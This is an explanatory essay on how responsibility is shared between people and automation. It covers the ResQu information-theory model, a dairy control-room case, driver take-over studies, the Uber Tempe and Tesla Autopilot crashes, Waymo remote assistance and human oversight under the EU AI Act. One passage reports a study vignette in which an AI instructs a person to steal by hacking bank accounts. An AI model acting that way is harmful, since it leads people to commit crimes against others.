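An operator who accepts whatever a reliable computer advises still presses the button, but it is not obvious how much of the result is the operator's doing. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University proposed a way to calculate it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They start from the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, trace the information that passes between person and machine, and work out how much of the final action comes from the person alone. They call this share causal responsibility. It is narrower than the tank operator's causal responsibility, which depended on whether acting differently would have changed the outcome.

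### Entropy and the operator's share

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit before it lands. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. To calculate entropy, multiply the probability *p* of each outcome by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

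*H = −Σ p × log₂ p*

For an operator who answers an alarm, Douer and Meyer's formula is

*operator's share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)*

where X is the operator's action (responding or not) and Y is the automation's signal (alarm or silence). H(X) is how uncertain the action is to somebody who has not seen the signal. H(X|Y) is how uncertain it is to somebody who has, averaged over alarms and silences. In the general version, X becomes the action that the person and machine together carry out, and Y becomes everything the automation measured, concluded and selected.

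Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and the operator does what it indicates 90 percent of the time, whether it sounds or stays silent. The operator then responds in half of all cases, so H(X) is one bit. Somebody who knows the signal can predict the action with 90 percent confidence, which leaves

*H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits*

The operator's share is therefore 47 percent. The share is 0 for an operator who always follows the alarm, because the action can be predicted completely from the alarm, and 100 percent for one whose actions have no connection with it. The values between these extremes are not intuitive. Going against the alarm one time in ten gives 47 percent, and one time in a hundred still gives 8 percent.

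### Sensitivity and thresholds

How often a sensible operator goes against an alarm depends on whether the operator or the alarm is better at recognising a fault. Douer and Meyer describe this ability with signal detection theory, which treats a detector's ability to tell two things apart and its readiness to raise the alarm as separate quantities.

In their laboratory task, a factory inspector looks for defective items, which tend to be longer than good ones. The lengths overlap, so nobody can sort the items perfectly. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two average lengths, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the length above which the inspector rejects an item. Accepting a defective item is a miss, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm.

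| Sensitivity | Threshold | Misses, as a share of defective items | False alarms, as a share of good items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Neutral | 31% | 31% |
| 2.3 | Neutral | 13% | 13% |
| 2.3 | Very cautious | 0.4% | 65% |

Better sensitivity reduces both errors, while moving the threshold exchanges one for the other. The best threshold depends on how common defects are and what each error costs. Signal detection theory expresses it as a ratio: how many times likelier the observed length must be for a defective item than for a good one before the inspector should reject it. In the experiments, 40 percent of items were defective, a false alarm left the inspector two points worse off than a correct answer, and a miss left them three points worse off. The best threshold was therefore

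*(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 1*

which means rejecting any item that looks more like a defective one than a good one.

An inspector with an automatic alarm needs two thresholds, a low one for when the alarm sounds and a high one for when it does not. The more sensitive the alarm, the further apart the thresholds should be. If the alarm is much better than the inspector, the thresholds are so far apart that the inspector's own observation almost never changes the decision.

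| Automation's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These figures assume that the operator and the designer agree on how serious each kind of error is. If they disagree so much that their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, the causal share of an operator with a third of the automation's sensitivity rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. The operator has good reason to overrule a better detector when its threshold reflects different priorities, as in the earlier example of the gas leak and the costly shutdown.

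The figures also apply only if the operator has independent evidence. Even a skilled operator who sees only the alarm has nothing to check it against.

### A false alert at the dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel, where an operator and a shift supervisor control 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent before the next delivery. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and shows a tank as empty when it still contains milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later workers on the production line see green product coming out.

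The calculation needs three kinds of input:

- **How often alerts are false.** Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so the 30 tanks produce 144 genuine alerts a day. With one false alert in 27 working days, about one alert in 4,000 is false.
- **How much the operator knows.** Operators connect the delivery pipes by hand and remember roughly when they filled each tank. They estimated that they could correctly judge whether a tank was empty 90 percent of the time.
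- **What mistakes cost.** Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to inspect a tank that turns out to be empty delays production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels.

Suppose an alert comes on and the operator believes the tank still has milk in it. The operator's memory is wrong far more often than the sensor, so the chance that there really is milk is only 0.225 percent. The expected costs are

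*flush: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels*

*inspect: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels*

The operator should flush the tank even when they suspect that the alert is false. An operator who follows this policy flushes after every alert and at no other time. The alert therefore determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's causal share are both zero.

This result does not depend on the exact inputs. Inspecting a suspicious tank would be worthwhile only if the operators' judgement were right about 99.8 percent of the time rather than 90 percent. Inspecting after every alert would take 36 hours a day.

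But the 90 percent is an average, and operators have better reasons for doubt in some cases than in others. A tank of milk lasts about four hours, so an operator who filled the tank half an hour ago has excellent evidence that it is not empty. The calculation gives the same result for that operator as for one who vaguely remembers a delivery some time that morning.

### What the staff believed

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the dairy and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

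| Incident | Loss | Control room operator | Quality manager | Shift supervisor and finance chief | Production line worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator flushes a recently filled tank | 10,000 shekels | Low | Full | Full | Full |
| Operator flushes a tank filled some hours earlier | 2,000 shekels | Low | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Operator doubts the alert and inspects an empty tank | 750 shekels | Low | Low | Responsible | Responsible |

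In the first two incidents, the operator took the best action under the model, but every respondent except the control room operator still assigned that operator substantial responsibility. In the third, most respondents approved of the inspection, although it is an expensive mistake under the model. Three of the five respondents held the operator responsible both for trusting an alert and for doubting one.

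The managers had a point about the first incident. The shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was out of the room, said the operator could have called to check. Calling is much cheaper than inspecting, but the calculation omits it. Even so, an operator with no particular reason for doubt risks only 1.3 shekels on average by flushing, so calling about all 144 alerts a day would hardly be worthwhile.

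One person in each job is too few to show what managers generally think, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The incidents also differed in the size of the loss and the plausibility of the alert, so it is impossible to tell which difference softened the judgements about the second incident.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

The dairy calculation describes an operator who knows all the probabilities and always chooses the cheapest action. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave the inspection task to 60 students to see how real people compare. Each student classified 100 items with a weak alarm (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (sensitivity 2.3). By changing how much the lengths overlapped, the researchers made half the students weak detectors and half strong ones. Another 30 weak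 detectors used two strong alarms, one with a neutral threshold and one with a very cautious threshold.

| Person | Alarm | Calculated share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% (43% in the second experiment) |
| Weak | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

Across the six group averages, the correlation between calculated and observed shares was 0.98. That shows the model ranks situations well, but a correlation can be high even when the values are far apart. For the weak detectors with a strong, neutral alarm, the observed share was nearly four times the calculated one. An ideal inspector in their position would go against the alarm in fewer than one case in fifty. In the simple example above, a share of about 46 percent meant going against it one time in ten. These students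 overestimated their own ability and would have done better by ignoring the items and copying the alarm.

These students contributed more to the outcome than the ideal inspector, but part of their contribution was mistakes, so a larger causal share is not necessarily better.

The students also rated how much they had relied on each alarm. Their ratings followed their observed shares closely, but depended most on how good they thought the alarm was. A company that oversells its automation could therefore make operators feel less responsible without changing what they do.

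This study reported that students rated their own and others' responsibility about equally, although Douer and colleagues cite it as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves. A later experiment, described in Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), partly supports that idea. It tested 30 pairs of students, with one performing the task while the other watched. The pairs generally agreed about how much the person doing the task had contributed. But those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the alarm instead of their own limits, and those watching did not sufficiently consider what the alarm could do.

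Two other findings suggest that observers focus on whoever carries out the act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that instructs a person to make money by hacking bank accounts. They judged the person to be more of a cause, and more blameworthy, than the AI. The parallel to the dairy is loose, because obeying an instruction to steal is worse than obeying a milk sensor. A closer parallel is the finding stated in the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*.

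How responsible operators feel also depends on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible responses, but an AI could block some of them, so each person had six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt as responsible as those with six.

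This may tempt designers to add a second button, because it might make operators feel responsible even if pressing it would never help. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants could also reject every response, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

### What the share leaves out

Suppose an alarm sounds half the time and gives the wrong signal once in 1,000 cases, and the operator catches every error. The operator's share is only about 1 percent, even though no error would be corrected without the operator. The formula measures how often the operator makes a difference, not how much the difference matters, so it is a poor guide to whether a plant with rare but disastrous failures needs an operator.

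The formula also does not measure whether the operator's contribution is any good. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100 percent, because their decisions do not depend on the alarm. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates reverses every outcome but has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the alarm can predict their decisions perfectly.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model also leaves out time. In the model, an operator who must approve each action has the same causal share as one who can only veto it. This is plausible if the operator has twenty minutes to decide. If the operator has two seconds, a machine that requires approval will usually do nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed will usually go ahead.

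The measure also assumes stable conditions, but operators learn and get tired. It treats the person and the machine differently, crediting the person with whatever the machine does not explain. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes an alternative that applies the same measure to both people and machines when they are moving around each other.

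In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) added two measures for single events, because an average over thousands of cases cannot show who caused one accident. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The second scores how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew.

In their example, a fault is present 20 percent of the time. The alarm sounds, which on its own would put the probability of a fault at 72 percent. The operator's own observation would put it at 1 percent. Combining the two gives 8 percent. The operator ignores the alarm, but there is a fault. The operator supplied 79 percent of the information and the decision was wrong, but it gets the maximum score of 1 for reasonableness because it had the better expected result.

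This separation is useful because investigators often judge a decision by how it turned out. The reasonableness score is less reliable. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts the best action's expected value from the chosen action's and raises *e* to the power of the result, so the score changes with the unit of measurement. For the dairy operator, inspecting a suspicious tank has an expected cost 737 shekels higher than flushing it. The inspection scores practically zero if the analyst works in shekels, but 0.48 if the analyst works in thousands of shekels.

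### Full liability with no causal share

Over the long run, the dairy operator adds nothing to the alerts. But on the day the milk was ruined, it would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button. An older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, captures this second fact. It assigns a person a responsibility of *1 ÷ (N + 1)*, where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others did, needed before the person's own action would have made the difference. At the dairy no such change was needed, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. Both findings are correct, but only the second is about the event that a court or manager has to judge.

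Legal responsibility also depends on duties, which do not shrink as automation improves. If the dairy makes the operator answerable for every flush, that duty stays the same whether the sensor is wrong once a day or once a year, even though the operator's causal share falls towards zero as the sensor improves. Tort law, which compensates people for breaches of legal duties, traditionally treats causation as all or nothing, so a claimant who shows that causation is more likely than not can recover full damages. Some rules instead divide damages according to each party's contribution, and Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help with that division.

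Whether blame should follow contribution is a separate question. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object to methods that blame whoever contributed most, and consider what each party should have known. They discuss an AI that decides easy cases itself and passes uncertain ones to a person. They hold the person responsible for mistakes on the cases passed on, and the AI and the designer of its referral rule responsible for mistakes on the cases it keeps, even if a person would have made the same mistakes. By similar reasoning, whoever designed an alert that gives no sign of doubt would be responsible for the ruined milk. Assigning part of that responsibility to the AI is harder to defend because, as Faas and colleagues point out, most philosophical accounts reserve moral agency for humans.

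Douer and Meyer criticize arrangements that give a person full responsibility and almost no influence. They write that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop may be "misleading and futile", and warn that the person may become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame when a system fails. Such operators may face unjustified legal claims and blame themselves. They may also lose motivation, or interfere too much to feel useful, as the weak detectors in the experiment may have done.

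As automation improves, Douer and Meyer see a choice between removing the operator and limiting the automation so that people still contribute. They leave that decision to regulators and designers, case by case. They mainly warn against the middle course of keeping an operator only to satisfy a rule. They also suggest giving operators more meaningful duties, and showing operators and managers how much the operator actually contributes.

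The dairy could flush tanks automatically and accept about one ruined batch a month. Or it could fit each tank with a second level sensor, which would give the operator independent evidence and a decision to make. Either would be fairer than requiring the operator to obey the alert and holding them fully responsible when it is false.

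## Automated driving: who must notice and who must take over

When the dairy misjudged its operator's role, it lost a tank of milk. Carmakers also have to decide what to leave to the person in the driving seat, and a wrong decision can kill people outside the car. The industry's usual classification of automated cars is largely a list of the duties that person keeps.

### What each level asks of the driver

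SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). As SAE International (2018) explained in the previous edition, the level depends on who does the driving and who handles the "fallback", which means taking over or making the car safe when the automation cannot continue. Levels 2 to 4 divide the work as follows:

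| Level | Detection | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: the car steers and controls its speed | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions | Car, including its own limits | Car decides that it needs the driver | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4: the car drives itself in certain conditions and needs no driver there | Car | Car | Car, which reaches a safe state unaided |

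A level 2 car may brake for an obstacle, but the driver cannot count on it to do so. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". United Nations rules for such systems leave the driver responsible because the system never completely takes over the driving.

At level 3 the driver becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching the road but must stay able to respond. This person must still notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request to take over. Some level 3 cars can also stop themselves when nobody responds, so they may look like level 4 cars, but a level 4 design never relies on the person to respond.

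The levels describe how the designer has divided the work, but they don't measure how well anyone does it. For example, classifying a car as level 2 assigns its driver to monitor it but doesn't keep the driver attentive.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

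When the car reaches one of its limits, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. It turns off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else, and within four seconds it must make the warning more insistent. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

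At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Most drivers in experiments respond well within that time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or another device.

Again, some drivers were much slower than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked. The slowest would have missed the ten-second mark, but nothing urgent was happening, so they had no reason to hurry.

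Drivers can also take the wheel before they are ready to drive. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Takeover time therefore measures when drivers start to act, which can be before they have finished diagnosing the situation.

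Regulation 157 deals sensibly with drivers who are slow to take over, because the car stops instead of crashing if they miss the ten-second deadline. A stationary car in a motorway lane is still dangerous, and the regulation gives no protection when the car fails to detect that it has reached its own limits. A driver who is allowed to look away has no reason to notice a hazard that the car hasn't detected.

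### The Tempe crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software was meant to do all the driving on mapped routes, and the car's designers ultimately wanted it to need no driver. Because the software was still in development, Uber put an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driving seat to monitor the road and intervene in emergencies. Her duties were much the same as those of a level 2 driver.

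The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
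| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
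| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator is steering | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg early but never made a correct diagnosis. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous locations. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road, without predicting that she would keep walking. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

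By the time the software recognised an emergency, avoiding a collision required more braking than its settings allowed. These settings limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in such cases the software delayed its response for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

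A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the software's limits on braking mattered as much as the delay. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests of the car's brakes imply a stopping distance of about 68 feet, so instant full braking could just have stopped it in time. If the software had braked at once but kept to its limits, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum force, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

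The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not give priority to one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that the system Uber disabled was a better safeguard than the one it installed.

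That left the operator, Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where the phone was. On an earlier lap, one such glance lasted 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Vasquez told investigators that the distraction had been the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

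The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure is the 3.9 seconds between the car leaving the curve and the impact, minus the roughly two seconds needed for a full stop. That figure is cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. An operator could have started braking nearly a second later and still stopped in time.

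### Who was prosecuted

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

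This looks like an example of the moral crumple zone that Douer and Meyer warned about. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, however, protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including Three Mile Island and the 2009 Air France crash.

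The idea is that blame falls on the nearest human, and that this person had only limited control over what happened. The first part fits the criminal case, in which Vasquez was the only defendant. Much of the evidence also supports the second. Five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It gave the remaining operator a tablet for recording unusual events, which meant looking away from the road. In the ten months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. But it rarely checked the footage from its in-car cameras, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The NTSB described the distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

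But an attentive operator in Vasquez's position would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The view was clear, and the training had covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The Lion Air crew, by contrast, were paying attention but had no display of the false reading that was activating MCAS. Douer and Meyer's measure would probably assign a causal share near zero to an operator who almost never intervened, even though Vasquez's attention would probably have saved a life.

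The moral crumple zone therefore better explains why nobody else was prosecuted than why Vasquez was. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

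Uber later made several changes that had been within its control before the crash. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second suppression and allowed braking to build up four times as quickly. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

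### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility, which the Arizona prosecution could not do. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system that steers and controls speed. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

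Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury attributed 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It found that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable McGee's inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

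Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owes $242.6 million in total, although the jury found it half as much at fault as the driver.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation,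 according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's part of the compensation.

The division of fault is a reasonable answer to the double bind. McGee was supposed to watch the road and didn't, but a company that sells a system drivers must monitor can foresee that some of them will stop monitoring it. The punitive damages are harder to assess because they depend on how badly Tesla behaved, not on how much it contributed to the crash. If the verdict stands, it will give carmakers a financial reason to check that drivers are paying attention, whatever the manual says.

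### The British alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 establishes in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel legally, and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, without a person controlling it or monitoring the road. Each authorised car must have a company that takes on this responsibility and that regulators can fine or otherwise penalise.

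The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person generally cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. If the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. After that, the person is liable as a driver again, whether or not they have touched the wheel.

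This immunity follows the division of work at level 3, since a person who has no duty to detect a hazard cannot commit an offence by missing it. But the transition period must be long enough for the driver to take over. A driver who needs 25 seconds to respond would lose the immunity before regaining control if the car allowed only ten.

The Act would probably not have helped either driver in the American cases. Autopilot requires constant supervision, so a car with only that system could not qualify as self-driving, and Uber's test car also relied on an operator to prevent crashes. The immunity protects people who are legally allowed to stop watching, but McGee and Vasquez had instructions to keep watching. The Act leaves the hardest problem, supervising automation that works nearly all the time, to ordinary driving law.

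Other parts of the Act are more relevant to the dispute about Autopilot. The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself without monitoring. Companies and their senior managers can also commit offences by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. For civil claims, under an earlier act, the insurer compensates victims of a self-driving car first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so victims need not prove what went wrong with the software.

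The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilot schemes without a safety driver from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no court has yet tested the immunity.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, but it may still need a person's help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls this help remote assistance and compares it to phoning a friend (Waymo, 2024). When a car meets a situation it cannot interpret, it can ask a remote agent for more information. It keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and it continues to use its own sensors after the agent replies. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

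A Waymo car detects its own uncertainty, a remote worker helps with the diagnosis, and the car carries out the action. The car can also reject the worker's suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some staff in the United States could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that they had done this only in training.

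Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, finds this account evasive. He points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person still performs some of it. An agent who tells a car that a lane is open, for instance, may determine where the car goes without having a steering wheel. Whether a remote worker counts as a driver matters legally, because a driver may need a local licence and may be liable for mistakes.

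According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This works if the cars seldom need help and do not all need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that had gone dark. Some stopped to ask for confirmation, and the requests created a backlog that delayed responses, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. If a tenth of the fleet asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need more than two minutes to clear the queue. As in the alarm flood at Milford Haven, one event increases the need for people and slows each person's response.

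Some problems need a person at the scene. After a shooting in March 2026, a police officer had to move a Waymo car with help from the company's remote staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch it to manual and drive it into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, which would still be a long delay for an ambulance waiting behind the car.

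Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies and found that they differ widely in the qualifications and response times of their remote staff, and in their use of workers overseas.

Remote help is of little use when a car does not detect that it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. It said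 the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

When a car's software classifies a closed lane as open, the error does not trigger a request for help, so hiring more agents would not solve that problem. The company would need another way to detect the mistake, such as a live feed of road closures or staff who watch for cars in places they should not be.

Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). But the company began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so those miles provide little evidence of how its cars behave around freeway construction crews.

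The cars had no human driver, so the regulator acted against the company. California will lift the restrictions only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and gradually restored them from late July. The state therefore has good reason to ask for evidence from construction closures that the cars have not encountered before.

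## Human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act relies partly on people to catch errors, although a wrong decision about a loan, a job application or a benefit claim usually looks like any other decision. Such errors are harder to spot than a driverless car entering a closed lane, which road workers and police can see.

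### From monitoring to the stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They roughly follow the sequence of detection, diagnosis and action:

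| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Stage | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Detection | Notice that refusals have doubled since Monday |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Detection and diagnosis | Read the file before agreeing with the score |
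| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Diagnosis | Know what risk of default a score represents |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Action on one decision | Approve an applicant the system refused |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Action on the whole system | Switch off the scoring |

Article 14 sets no time limit for detecting, diagnosing or acting on errors, and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. By contrast, the UN rules for level 3 cars give a driver at least ten seconds to take over in most cases.

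Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticise the list as a loose collection of items. It ranges from a specific design feature, the stop button, to a vague requirement to "understand" a system's limits. It mentions automation bias, which is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers. It also leaves out the system's inputs, although a loan officer who sees only a score cannot notice that the applicant's income is missing a zero.

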